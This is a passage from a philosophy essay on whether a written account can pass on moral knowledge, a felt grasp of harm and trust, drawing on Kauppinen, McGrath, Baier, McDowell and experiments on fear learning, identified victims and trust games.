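Kauppinen tries to explain what Ben would be missing even if he knew everything on the pages. He distinguishes knowing something from grasping it, using an example from David Bourget. You may know that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth. Then you learn that this is roughly the difference between a basketball and a small apple seed, and you picture the two together. According to Bourget, you now grasp what you only knew before.

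On Kauppinen's account, Jackson's Mary, who has never seen colour, can partly grasp redness. She can do so by inference, since she knows that anything red is coloured and that redness has to do with how surfaces reflect light, and by deference, since she is disposed to follow others in what they call red. But she lacks phenomenal grasp, which requires an experience whose felt character shows what it is for something to be red. Kauppinen assumes that where phenomenal grasp of a property is possible, nobody fully grasps the property without it.

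Kauppinen then asks what sort of experience could show what it is for something to be bad. Values differ from most other properties because they call for a response. For example, a disgusting thing gives people a reason to avoid it. So an experience that revealed a value would have to feel good or bad and also direct the person to do something. He can't think of any experience that does both except an emotion or a similar feeling, such as attraction or aversion.

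This depends on a theory of emotion that Kauppinen develops from the Stoics. They held that when a building collapses nearby, even a wise person goes pale for a moment but can then refuse to accept that there is anything to fear. Kauppinen similarly thinks that an emotional experience directs a person toward a response, which they can accept or reject. Guilt directs people to make amends in order to repair a relationship, and grief directs them to dwell on what they have lost in order to keep it central to their lives. The experience also directs them to treat some feature of its object as a "presumptively decisive" reason for the response, meaning one to act on unless there are weighty considerations against doing so.

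If we apply his definition to Ana, she phenomenally grasps that the colleague's behaviour was offensive only if three conditions hold:

1. She has an experience that feels bad and prompts her to respond to what he did in a way typical of anger, such as demanding that he admit it.
2. The experience prompts her to treat what he did as a presumptively decisive reason to respond in that way.
3. She accepts that it is such a reason.

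Kauppinen leaves open whether these conditions are enough. None of them requires a person to want to do anything. Someone who reads about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti may be angry with the enslavers but have no motive to act, because it is far too late.

### Jean and the stolen coin

Kauppinen's main argument is that people sometimes know something is bad but fully grasp it only after they have a feeling about it. His example, Last Theft, comes from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Jean, an embittered former convict, steals an orphan boy's only money just after a bishop has saved him from arrest by lying to the police. Jean is still confused about what kind of person he is. He knows that the theft is wrong and that he has no excuse, but he ignores this. Later he thinks about the harm he has done and the bishop's kindness, and lies awake weeping with guilt and shame. In Hugo's words,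 he now sees himself "with a clearness which he had never hitherto witnessed".

According to Kauppinen, Jean couldn't have grasped how badly he had behaved without the feelings. If he had looked for the boy and tried to return the coin, but had felt no different from someone doing his taxes to stay out of trouble, he still wouldn't have grasped it.

Someone might object that Jean first saw clearly what he had done and then felt guilty as a result. Kauppinen answers that a state counts as seeing a value clearly, in his sense, only if it feels bad and calls for a response, and that any such state is already a feeling. This answer works only if seeing clearly must be an experience that displays what badness is. A simpler possibility is that Jean stopped ignoring what he knew. Similarly, a man who finally reads a bill he has left unopened for weeks may feel dread, but he learns what he owes by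 reading the bill.

*Knowing Value and Acknowledging Value* supports a different reading by arguing that emotions respond to values that people are already aware of. If Maria admires a protester for his courage, his courage is her reason for admiring him. But a sunset isn't anyone's reason for perceiving it. This difference suggests that emotions are a way of acknowledging things rather than becoming aware of them. Peter acknowledges his colleagues as colleagues by treating them as colleagues should be treated, because that is what they are. If he treats them as mere rivals for promotion, he fails to acknowledge them, even though he knows they are his colleagues. Jean may have been in the same position with the boy.

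If this is right, Ben's calm is a fault in how he responds to Ana, not a gap in what he has learned from her, so it would be a mistake to ask whether her pages can give him knowledge he lacks. Last Theft doesn't settle whether it is right, because Jean gains the feeling and the clarity on the same night.

### Where feeling runs out

Kauppinen's other argument is that people have trouble grasping values in just the cases where they have trouble feeling. A thousand deaths are much worse than one, but people don't feel a thousand times worse about them. In experiments, people have even given more to save one named child than to save eight. They also find it hard to grasp how much worse the thousand deaths are, as we would expect if grasping a value requires feeling.

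But the same limits can be used to argue against his view. People know that a thousand deaths are worse than one because they can count, and when they decide how to spend a hospital's budget, the count is a better guide than the feeling. If nobody fully grasps the largest harms, a full grasp can't be necessary for judging them well.

Alison Hills raises a related worry about moral principles, which don't seem to be something anyone could perceive. It is also hard to say what feeling corresponds to the principle that people have a strong reason to keep promises they made freely. Kauppinen replies that people grasp principles through feelings about particular cases, which is why papers in ethics contain so many examples, and that people who can't do this for a principle don't phenomenally grasp it.

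He also predicts that people who can't feel guilt, who may include psychopaths, won't fully understand what it is for an act to be wrong, though they might know that they have wronged someone and might avoid wrongdoing when it suits them. He expects them to struggle to see why they must not hurt people whatever they themselves want, and so to have difficulty in new situations. This prediction is his most useful claim because it could turn out to be false. It also goes beyond his definition, which implies only that such people lack a certain experience. They might still judge new cases well by working from the reasons, as Hills's six abilities would allow.

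Feeling may also affect what people do with a judgement they have already made. Kauppinen thinks that felt wrongness is harder to rationalise away than wrongness that is merely known. He imagines someone who knows that it is wrong to cut off water and electricity to a million enemy civilians but doesn't feel it. This person may look for a loophole or exaggerate the military advantage. Feeling the wrongness would keep their attention on the reasons against the act, which is why he calls phenomenal grasp a "rationalization-stopper".

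This seems true of Jean, who can't make excuses once he feels guilty. Yet the person in Kauppinen's example is also angry with the enemy, and the anger makes it easier to explain away what the blockade does to civilians. So a feeling that fits its object can protect a judgement while another feeling helps to undermine it. Someone who felt neither, and who had nothing to gain from the blockade, might not need a feeling to protect their judgement. Ben does need one, because he wants his new colleagues to like him and will be tempted to decide that Ana exaggerated.

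### Fred, Barney and Wilma

Kauppinen's cases concern people who already know that something is wrong. In *Moral Experience* (2022), Hutton argues that emotion is also how people find such things out. He focuses on moral beliefs that people form directly in response to experience, without inference. He uses "moral experience" to mean whatever state these beliefs rest on, and argues that this state is emotion.

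McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, describes Hutton's examples. Fred is a utilitarian who thinks that slavery could be justified if it produced more happiness than the alternatives. He watches *Roots*, a television drama about slavery in America, and changes his mind. Barney, who can't feel emotion, watches it too and doesn't change his mind. Hutton thinks the best explanation is that Fred had an emotional experience and Barney didn't. Wilma, who starts with the same opinion as Fred, reads the book instead, feels emotion, and also changes her mind. Since she only read about slavery, Hutton concludes that moral experience isn't a kind of perception.

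McGrath answers with a parallel case. Alice watches a film of *The Scarlet Letter* and comes to believe that Hester is wearing a scarlet letter. Betty comes to believe the same thing by reading the novel. Betty has formed a belief about a colour without seeing it, but it would be absurd to conclude that experiences of colour aren't perceptual. In general, what a belief is about doesn't determine where it came from. McGrath can therefore agree that emotion explains the difference between Fred and Barney and still deny that all direct moral beliefs must rest on emotion.

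Her point also helps Barney, because his failure to learn from the drama doesn't show that he couldn't learn that slavery is always wrong in some other way, for instance from Fred. Barney also keeps his old opinion only because the example is written that way. We can easily imagine a viewer without emotions who notices what slavery does to families, realises he had left this out of his calculation, and changes his mind.

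One might also wonder whether Fred has learned anything. He thought slavery could be justified in certain circumstances, and a drama can make someone cry without showing that those circumstances are impossible. Hutton has since tried to address such worries. In *Emotion-enriched moral perception* (2024), he argues that emotions may shape what people perceive as wrong, but that such a perception justifies a belief only if the emotion behind it is justified. Elsewhere, he says that people who rely on their emotions must learn to notice signs that an emotion is mistaken.

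Wilma's case is the most relevant to Ana and Ben, because she got both the feeling and the new belief from a book. If her experience was as good as Fred's, nobody needs to witness slavery, or even watch actors portray it, to learn what Fred learned. But Wilma does need to be able to feel something when she reads.

### Maria von Herbert

McGrath still thinks that people who lack feeling are missing something. Her moral counterpart to Jackson's Mary is Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Immanuel Kant in despair. McGrath stipulates that von Herbert has studied Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* exhaustively and understands what morality requires and why. But von Herbert told Kant that she felt a vast emptiness inside her and wrote, "Nothing attracts me."

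According to McGrath, von Herbert lacks privileged access to moral value. Saltiness is in some way made for taste, as blue is for sight. You can find out that a pretzel is salty by looking at the salt on it, but tasting it is the privileged way. McGrath suggests that the privileged way of experiencing moral value involves feeling drawn to some things and repelled by others. She admits that the comparison with Mary is imperfect, because Mary's experience clearly lacks colour until she leaves her room, whereas it is controversial whether anybody's experience contains moral qualities.

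On McGrath's account, affect helps people make moral judgements in two ways. It directs attention, as when fifteen-month-old children look longer at a situation in which something is socially amiss. It also helps people get from what they see to a judgement. If you saw an exasperated parent hit a child in a car park, you would probably judge at once that it was cruel, and revulsion might help you do so. But McGrath thinks people can also make justified moral judgements while feeling nothing, or even while having a contrary feeling, just as they can make justified judgements about colours they haven't seen.

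She still thinks that von Herbert's emptiness makes her worse at knowing things, because she doesn't notice what matters morally around her. This is hard to reconcile with the stipulation that von Herbert is a moral expert, unless her expertise covers only general moral truths. She might know everything about cruelty and fail to notice the parent in the car park, just as Ben could pass Ana's test and still miss an insult at a real meeting.

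### What can't be passed on by description

Even if emotions justify evaluative beliefs, Ana can still pass on what she knows. Ben can take her word for it or believe her because of the facts she reports, and Brady's objection only strengthens Ben's position.

If emotions supply evaluative concepts, how well a reader can understand a description depends on what feelings they have had. Ben has had the feelings he needs to understand the pages. A reader who had never had any feelings might not fully understand "humiliating", and more description wouldn't necessarily help, because it would use other words of the same kind. That reader might still learn to apply the word correctly by studying how other people use it.

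The claim about grasp does imply that description can't transfer that grasp, but only if description means giving information. Suppose Kauppinen is right, and Ben has read every fact about the meeting but feels nothing. Another page of facts won't give him a phenomenal grasp of how bad it was. But Kauppinen's conditions require a fitting feeling, not presence at the event, and he allows that people can get angry about something they have only read about. If the pages make Ben angry with the colleague, and he accepts that what the colleague did is a good reason for anger, he meets all three conditions. The pages would then have worked by evocation as well as by informing him, because they caused a feeling in him, which they could not do for a reader who was unable to feel.

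In *Knowing the Normative World*, Lord likewise distinguishes knowing a moral fact from being in a position to appreciate it. Lord thinks that people can perceive moral facts directly, chiefly by sight. This gives them "appreciative knowledge", which lets them respond to the facts with fitting appreciation. On this view, there is no general rule against deferring to someone else, and a person can gain knowledge by doing so, but deference never provides the direct access that appreciative knowledge needs.

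Lord says the same of many forms of inference. This is more surprising, because most philosophers who worry about moral deference recommend that people work things out for themselves. On Lord's view, if Ben ignored Ana's verdict and carefully inferred from the facts on her pages that the colleague had wronged her, he might have no more appreciative knowledge than if he had taken her word for it.

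## What a text can carry about harm and trust

Ana wrote her two pages to teach Ben that the colleague had harmed her and that Ben shouldn't confide in him. Each lesson has the same five parts (the verdict, the reasons, the weight, the grasp of badness and the pull to act), but the pages don't convey them equally well in both lessons.

### What Ana can write about the harm

Ana can state the verdict in a sentence and give the reasons in a paragraph, including details she noticed only afterwards, such as that the colleague looked round the table before he began to imitate her.

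The seriousness of a harm is easier to convey than one might expect, because much of it depends on the harm's later effects. Ana slept badly for a week. She turned down the next presentation, and someone else gave it and got the credit. Ben can learn these facts as easily as the date of the meeting. They may even give him a more accurate idea of the harm than Ana got from her feeling. While people were laughing, she believed that nobody in the department would ever take her seriously again, but a month later most of them had forgotten about it.

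Ana has to use comparisons to convey how bad it was to go through. It was worse than failing her driving test and not as bad as her father's illness, and she would have given up a month's pay to avoid it. These comparisons put the harm on a scale, but Ben can tell how bad a point on the scale is only if he has felt something on it himself. He has, since he has failed exams and been ill. A reader who had never suffered would learn only how the harms rank and what Ana would give up to avoid them. That is still roughly what a person needs to decide which of two harms to prevent. The lack of experience would matter more if the reader had to choose between getting something they wanted and sparing someone else pain.

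Ana can also give Ben an instruction in place of the pull to act, such as "If he starts on someone else, tell him it isn't funny." Ben can resolve to do this, but only in the cases Ana thought of. And if Kauppinen is right that fully grasping a value takes a feeling, Ben will fully grasp it from "I wanted to disappear" only if those words make him feel something.

### Trusting and predicting

"He repeats what people tell him if it will get a laugh" is a prediction about someone's behavior, and Ben can use it as he would use a forecast of rain. Annette Baier and Karen Jones both argue that trust involves more than predicting what someone will do.

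Baier points out in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people can still rely on someone they no longer trust. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not let them down. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their good will. A person who trusts someone gives them an opportunity to harm her and is confident that they won't take it, which is why they can betray her.

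She analyses trust as letting another person look after something you care about, with some discretion over how they do it. One of her examples is close to Ana's case. If she confides her troubles to a friend, she trusts the friend to listen and keep them private, and not to try to solve them. But unless she swears the friend to secrecy, she leaves the friend some discretion over when to share what she said. The colleague had the same discretion. If he had quietly asked an accountant to check the figure Ana was unsure of, she might have been annoyed or grateful, but it isn't clear that he would have betrayed her.

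Cogley's *Trust and the Trickster Problem* sets out and criticises the account of trust in a 1996 paper by Jones. On Jones's account, to trust someone is to be optimistic about their good will and competence in some area, and to expect that the thought of your counting on them will move them directly. So Ana expected the colleague to keep quiet partly because she was counting on him. If he had kept quiet only because he had forgotten what she told him, she would have predicted his silence correctly, but he wouldn't have lived up to her trust.

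Jones thinks this optimism is a feeling, and writes that "trusting is more like hoping than like predicting". Her evidence is that trust changes how people interpret what they see. Othello, for example, can't see that Iago means him harm, although anyone less biased in Iago's favour could.

Cogley replies that beliefs can bias people too. Someone who thinks a person is likeable tends to credit them with other good qualities, even without hope. He also thinks hope is not enough for trust. A woman whose husband has been unfaithful might stop checking up on him because she believes the thought of her will keep him faithful, or because checking upsets the children and she decides to take the risk. She trusts him only in the first case, however much she hopes in the second. Cogley concludes that trust is a belief. He adds that the person who trusts must believe she is entitled to the other's good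 will, because a swindler may also count on his victim's good will but has no right to feel betrayed if she keeps her money.

If Cogley is right, Ana can write down every belief about the colleague that she has given up. She now thinks that he didn't wish her well, that it made no difference to him that she was counting on him, and that he owed her better. Jones's later view is just as easy to state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, she stopped defining trust by good will because the term either covered too little or became a label for almost any positive motive. She now holds that trustworthy people treat being counted on as a reason to come through.

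So a person who trusts someone believes that they are reliable and also has a view about why. A sentence can state that view, but it may not produce the attitude that goes with it. The encyclopedia reports Jones's observation that people can believe someone is trustworthy and still distrust them. Ben may do the opposite, believing that the colleague is untrustworthy but still trusting them. Being on guard seems to be a way of living by what one knows rather than a further piece of knowledge. Trust-game experiments, in which people decide how much money to risk on a partner, can test whether a warning is enough to put someone on guard.

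Ana's pages may discourage trust more effectively than they create it. Baier thinks that trust is easier to maintain than to start, and never hard to destroy. Most people, she says, can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. Ana also wrote that one woman at the table didn't laugh. This gives Ben a reason to talk to that woman first, but he would be rash to tell her his secrets for that reason alone, since she may not have heard the joke.

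Ana's distrust, like her anger, may be a response to signs she can't put into words, which Ben won't get from the pages. The encyclopedia notes that a person's reasons for trusting or distrusting someone can be too subtle or too numerous to list, and can include body language and a long history of dealing with other people.

But such reactions can also carry prejudice. If Ana has begun to distrust everyone with the colleague's accent, Ben is better off not picking that up from her. Jones also thinks distrust tends to sustain itself, because it draws attention to whatever supports it. Ana may hear the colleague's next kind remark as a trick, whereas Ben, who has only the forecast, might notice sooner if the man changed.

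The table sets out what Ana can write about each part of the two lessons, and what Ben may still lack after reading it.

| What the emotion might teach | What Ana can write about the harm | What she can write about trust | What the pages may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | "What he did was wrong." | "Don't confide in him." | Nothing, if Ben has good reason to believe her |
| The reasons | The confidence, the imitated voice, the laughter | He didn't wish her well, and it made no difference to him that she was counting on him | Signs she reacts to but can't name; the ability to recognise the next case |
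| The weight | The bad nights, the lost presentation, the month's pay | Which secrets he could do damage with, and which are harmless | A felt sense of the scale, for a reader who has never suffered; influence over Ben when he wants something else |
| A grasp of what badness is | "I wanted to disappear." | "I felt betrayed, not just unlucky." | All of it, if it takes a feeling and the words don't cause one |
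| The pull to act | "If he does it to someone else, speak up." | "Talk to him about work and nothing else." | Reactions that come without a decision, in situations the instructions don't mention |

### Whether a rule could do it

The ability to recognise the next case is probably the most useful thing in the last column, and Ana might try to write a rule for it. "Never repeat what someone told you in confidence" is a start, but it forbids what the manager did in Ana's second test case, which was to break a trainee's confidence to get the trainee help. If Ana adds "unless it's for their own good", the rule allows a colleague to announce her doubts to the whole room to cure her nerves.

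Baier describes a similar case, in which a stranger in a library seizes her from behind and explains, apparently sincerely, that it was to teach her to be more careful. Baier would want to know why her long-term safety was any of the stranger's business. Ana could therefore add "and only if it's your business". But Ben would then have to work out what counts as his business, which may be no easier than his original question.

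John McDowell argued in 1979 that a kind person's reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires is a form of knowledge, unlike the instinct of a lioness defending her cubs. But he thought nobody could write this knowledge out as a code for others to apply mechanically, because following any code, however carefully written, would sometimes be plainly wrong.

This can make moral knowledge sound mysterious. McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add two and carries on past 1,000 with 1,002 and 1,004. The pupil continues as other people do because he shares their sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, not because the rule guides him like a rail. His teacher's examples are all compatible with his going on differently after 1,000, and any further explanation could be misunderstood too. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, ethics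 is no more mysterious for depending on it.

McDowell, following Stanley Cavell, says that people who apply a concept to new cases in the same way share interests, feelings and a sense of humour, among other things. If their agreement depends on shared feelings, a reader without those feelings might study a hundred betrayals and still misjudge the next one, as a pupil might write 1,004 after 1,000 and sincerely believe that he was still adding two.

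Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, give a further reason to doubt that a rule could be enough. They hold that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. For example, laughter usually counts in favour of a joke, but it made things worse when the colleague imitated Ana.

### A pattern without a rule

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be some pattern in the ordinary, non-moral features of wrong acts, and that learners must be able to pick it up. People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, and they agree often enough to understand one another. If wrong acts had nothing in common except that they were wrong, the examples would not help a learner with the next case.

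A follower of McDowell can answer that the pattern is there but only people with certain concerns can see it, and that a description leaving out those concerns would make the cases look like a jumble. This may be true of how people find the pattern, but it is less convincing as a claim about what anyone could find. Ana's feelings may have helped her interpret what she saw and heard of the colleague, but they gave her no further information from the room. If she reliably tells betrayals from harmless teasing, some combination of things she could see, hear and remember separates the two, though it may be far too complicated for her to state.

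A learner can use a pattern that nobody has stated. Children pick up the grammar of their language from sentences, years before anyone explains its rules to them. Nguyen (2023), in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, discusses something similar in judgements about art. Nobody has found a usable rule for inferring that a painting is harmonious from plain features, such as how many of its lines are straight. Once critics have judged a film to be funny, they can easily point to what makes it so, although they couldn't have inferred from those features that it would be. Yet Nguyen thinks that a sufficiently advanced machine-learning system might accurately predict which action films are awesome.

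Ana is in the critic's position. She can say afterwards that it was the imitated voice that turned a joke into an insult, but she couldn't have given Ben a rule about voices beforehand. Her two pages are only one example, and countless patterns would fit it. If Ben read ten thousand such accounts, with victims, bystanders and offenders disagreeing about what had happened, he might become very good at judging the next one, and still be no better than Ana at explaining how he did it. (Engineers already train language models on stories in the hope of something like this.)

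However, he would be learning the pattern from accounts in which someone had already picked out what mattered, as in Ana's test cases. The accounts would also leave out whatever people don't think to write about. Someone who has been slighted in a small way every day for years may never record any of the slights, so a reader could easily conclude that harm usually comes in dramatic incidents.

### Informing and evoking

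The discussion so far has treated Ana's pages as information, which a plain list of facts would convey just as well. Novels also work by evoking feelings in readers, as *Roots* does for Hutton's Wilma. To distinguish evoking from informing, one can ask what a reader would lose by reading an accurate summary instead.

Part of what a novel loses in summary is information, since no summary has room for its thousands of details. A reader without feelings could learn from all of those details. Feelings may help a reader notice some of them, but they are in the text for anyone to find. If the lesson lies in the feeling itself, though, a reader without feelings could memorize the book and still not learn it.

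Ana's pages may also make Ben feel something different from what she felt. She felt humiliated, but he is more likely to feel angry with the colleague or sorry for her. To feel anything like her humiliation, he would have to imagine himself standing at the front of the room. Psaila (2024) argues that readers can find out what certain experiences are like by taking up a fictional character's point of view in this way, and that doing so can also make them more aware of other people.

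Daniel Vanello connects imagination with moral understanding in *Moral understanding, affect, and the imagination*. Kauppinen counts him among the philosophers who think that fully grasping a value requires a fitting emotion. If both emotion and imagination matter, Ben's absence from the meeting may not be a great obstacle, because he can imagine being there and respond to what he imagines. But he has to construct the feeling from ones he has had before, and he may get it wrong. If Ben is hard to embarrass, he could imagine himself in Ana's place, find that he would have laughed along, and decide that she was making a fuss. He would do better to imagine being Ana, and for that he also needs the information in her pages.

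Another weakness of evocation is that it works just as well for falsehoods. The colleague could write two pages of his own about a nervous man who made one clumsy joke, after which half the department stopped speaking to him. If he wrote well, Ben might feel sorry for him, but that feeling would not be evidence that the story was true.

### Whether fiction helps people understand one another

If readers learn about other people by imagining their points of view, reading fiction should make them better at understanding others. In 2013, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading a few pages of literary fiction improved people's scores on tasks such as judging what someone is feeling from a photograph of their eyes. Later attempts to repeat the result with more participants largely failed.

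David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined fourteen experiments in a 2018 meta-analysis, *Fiction Reading Has a Small Positive Impact on Social Cognition*. People who read fiction scored about 0.15 of a standard deviation higher on social cognition than those who read non-fiction or nothing. With that difference, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other group about 54% of the time.

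This evidence only weakly supports the idea that novels teach people about harm or trust. Most of the experiments tested readers soon after a short text, so they don't rule out a larger effect from a lifetime of reading novels. But recognising that a pair of eyes looks worried is also much easier than noticing that a joke has humiliated someone, and it doesn't require caring about the person, since confidence tricksters need to read faces too.

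### One child or eight

Psychologists have also studied whether a vivid description of one victim moves people more than a number does. In a 2005 study, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to expensive treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. Only some participants saw the children's names, ages and photographs. Identifying the single child raised contributions considerably, while identifying the eight made almost no difference. Participants also reported the most distress when they read about one identified child.

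Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found a similar contrast in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). They gave people five dollars and a chance to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. People who got both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story seems to have made people less generous.

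These famous results have not held up well. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis found an overall correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which would explain about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people help. In 2023, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the 2007 study with a much larger sample and found no sign that people gave more to an identified victim. Vivid descriptions may still move people in other settings, but we shouldn't assume that Ana's account will influence Ben more than a list of facts just because it is vivid.

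Where vividness does affect donations, it might be because people who read about Rokia understand something that people who read the statistics miss. The statistics are accurate, but they may leave readers with little idea of what hunger does to a child. If so, the people who read about Rokia gave an amount closer to what hunger merits, and the others gave less because they had learned little about the harm from the statistics.

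People felt more for one child than for eight, which is hard to explain if the photographs only helped them appreciate what was at stake for a child. Eight photographs should then have helped at least as much as one. In another study, Kogut and Ritov found that the preference for the single child reversed when people had to choose between helping that child and helping the group. So the people who felt more for the single child probably didn't believe that one child mattered more than eight. Their feeling could be a fair response to that child but a poor guide to how much to give, because it didn't grow with the number of children.

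The same thing could happen with trust. If the colleague had kept forty other people's secrets over ten years, Ana could say so in one sentence, and Ben might hardly notice it after two pages about the afternoon the colleague revealed hers.

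## Experiments that compare being told with living through it

Would Ben have learned more by living through Ana's afternoon than by reading about it? Psychologists have tested simpler versions of this question. They teach people a lesson, such as "this picture means an electric shock" or "this button usually pays", either in words or by experience, and compare what they then feel, expect and do. These lessons are far cruder than Ana's, but researchers can keep their content the same and change only how people learn it, which would be impossible with an afternoon at work.

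### Being told to expect a shock

If a picture appears several times just before a shock, people soon begin to sweat when they see it. In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues used a verbal warning instead of shocks. They told people that one stimulus meant they might get a shock and that another meant they were safe. The first stimulus produced more activity in the left amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to threats, even though only words had connected it with pain. This activity correlated with sweating, which the researchers measured by the skin's electrical conductance.

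This need not conflict with Fletcher's thesis that a bare verdict rarely produces a moral sentiment. People who hear "You may get a shock" learn exactly what there is to be afraid of, but Ben doesn't learn what there is to resent when he hears "He did something wrong."

Warnings also make children fear things they have never met. *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?* (Raes, De Houwer and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which Andy Field and his colleagues told children about an invented monster called Makis, "12ft tall with huge sharp fangs for eating children with". After warnings like this, children reported more fear of the things described, reacted to them physically and kept away from them.

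Raes and colleagues tested whether experiencing real shocks adds anything after people have been warned about them. They showed 32 students three snowflake patterns and told them that two would sometimes bring a shock and the third never would. In a training phase, one of the two dangerous patterns brought shocks, while the other brought only a drawing of a lightning bolt. The researchers explained that the drawing stood in for a shock, to spare the students too many shocks before the main experiment. They then told the students that all shocks from then on would be real, and measured their reactions without giving any more.

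The students expected a shock after both patterns, and sweated about equally at both. At first, though, they said they were more afraid of the pattern that had actually hurt them. Experience seems to have added something to the fear they felt without changing what they believed would happen. (With only 32 students, the experiment could have missed a small difference in sweating.)

Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *Safe From Harm*, people learned to avoid a shock through experience, through instructions, or by working out that one stimulus was equivalent to another they already knew to be dangerous. All three groups avoided it to about the same degree. But *Words putting pain in motion*, a study of people's fear of painful movements, found that those who had felt the pain became more afraid than those who had only been warned.

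A warning may also change what people learn from a later experience. Raes and colleagues describe another study in which children aged six to eight heard something threatening about an unfamiliar animal, had a bad encounter with it, or both. The warning alone and the encounter alone had similar effects, but the encounter had a larger effect on children who had heard the warning first. A similar study with adults found no such increase. If Ben is like the children, Ana's pages might have most of their effect later, when the colleague first makes a joke at his expense.

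### A cue too brief to notice

Andreas Olsson and Phelps looked for a subtler difference in 2004. Their participants learned to fear a face by getting shocks with it, watching someone else get them, or being told that shocks would come. The researchers then showed the face again, sometimes so briefly before another picture that people weren't supposed to notice it. According to *Social modulation of decision-making*, a review of research on several species, people who had felt or watched the shocks reacted to the face even when they hadn't noticed it, while those who had only been told about the shocks reacted only when they saw it.

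If this is right, Ana may have something that Ben can't get from her pages. She could tense up at the colleague's tone before working out what was wrong with it, whereas Ben would have to notice the tone and then connect it with what he had read. The result for watching suggests that Ben could have acquired the same quick reaction by sitting at the table that afternoon, without anyone humiliating him.

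Later research makes it risky to rely on this finding. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, examined 41 studies that tried to teach people to fear something while hiding its connection with the shock. They found no convincing evidence that this works. Studies with better methods were less likely to conclude that people had learned without awareness, and there were signs that journals had favoured positive results. Olsson and Phelps's participants, by contrast, learned the connection openly, and only some of the later showings were hidden. But the test used the same technique to hide those pictures, and a picture shown for 33 milliseconds can be invisible to one person and clear to another.

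*Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* (2014), however, found that people learned to fear pictures shown subliminally, and that pictures of wallabies worked as well as pictures of snakes. *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces* describes the earlier results on sweating and startle as inconsistent.

Learning by watching may also depend on knowledge that people can state. In *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure*, 35 men each watched a friend get shocks after one cue and not after another. Every observer reacted strongly when his friend did. But when the observers saw the cues themselves, only those who could say which cue had meant a shock sweated more at that cue. Similarly, someone at Ana's table could feel dreadful for her without learning what to be alarmed by, because they never worked out what the colleague had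 done.

### A partner's reputation and a partner's conduct

In *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward*, Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005) had people read descriptions of three partners before playing a trust game with them. The descriptions portrayed one partner as a good person, one as a bad person and one as neutral. In the game, all three partners rewarded trust equally often.

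Players could have learned this from the results, but they kept taking more risks with the "good" partner. The brain scans fit their choices. The caudate nucleus, a region that helps people learn by trial and error, normally responds differently to good and bad results. It did so clearly for the neutral partner, only weakly for the bad one and not at all for the good one. The researchers concluded that what people already believe about someone's character can make them rely less on feedback.

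So what people read about a person's character can affect how much they risk on that person, and the effect can outlast contrary experience. This doesn't fit easily with Baier's remark that trust is never hard to destroy. The players went on trusting a partner they had only read about, even though that partner let them down as often as the others did. Still, people may risk a little money in a laboratory more readily than confide a fear to someone at work.

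The players may have been reasonable. If you have good reason to think someone honest, it makes sense to treat one bad result as a misunderstanding, and the better your reason, the longer you should keep doing so. The players may have kept taking the risk because the descriptions made them feel warmly towards the good partner, or just because the descriptions gave them a belief. The experiment doesn't show which.

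Ana's pages might influence Ben too strongly. If she misjudged the colleague, Ben could have months of decent dealings with him and learn very little from them. And if Ben had first read a glowing profile of the colleague in the staff newsletter and the colleague then betrayed him, he might be slow to learn from it.

### Seven dealings without a betrayal

Suppose Ben reads nothing about the colleague and has to learn from his own dealings with him. The colleague betrays one confidence in ten, and whether he betrays one doesn't depend on what he did with the others. Ben confides in him seven times. The chance that he keeps any one confidence is 0.9, so the chance that he keeps all seven is 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times:

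0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

Ben therefore has a 48% chance of never meeting a betrayal, in which case he might well conclude that the colleague is completely safe. He has a 37% chance of meeting exactly one, which would suggest that the colleague betrays one confidence in seven, and a 15% chance of meeting two or more, which would suggest a rate of at least two in seven. Ben can't observe the true rate in seven dealings, but he can learn it by being told, "He betrays about one confidence in ten." He would have to confide in the colleague 29 times to have a 95% chance of meeting even one betrayal.

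Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, showed that people choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them by trying the options. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of options, such as a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what came up before making one choice that counted. The table shows how many students took the gamble in three of the six problems, with 25 students in each group.

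| The choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 points for certain, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 points for certain, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |

The first row is closest to Ben's situation because it involves a rare but serious loss. Students who learned from experience were twice as likely to risk it as those who had read about it. In the second row, the median student tried the risky button seven times, and 18 of the 25 (72%) never saw the 32 points. That is more than the 48% in Ben's case, partly because some students pressed the button fewer than seven times.

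Of the students who tried the buttons in the first problem, twelve saw the large loss less often than its odds would suggest, and all twelve took the gamble. The other thirteen saw it at least as often as its odds would suggest, and six of them (46%) took the gamble, compared with 36% of the readers. The groups are tiny, but they provide no evidence that seeing the loss made people more careful than reading about it did.

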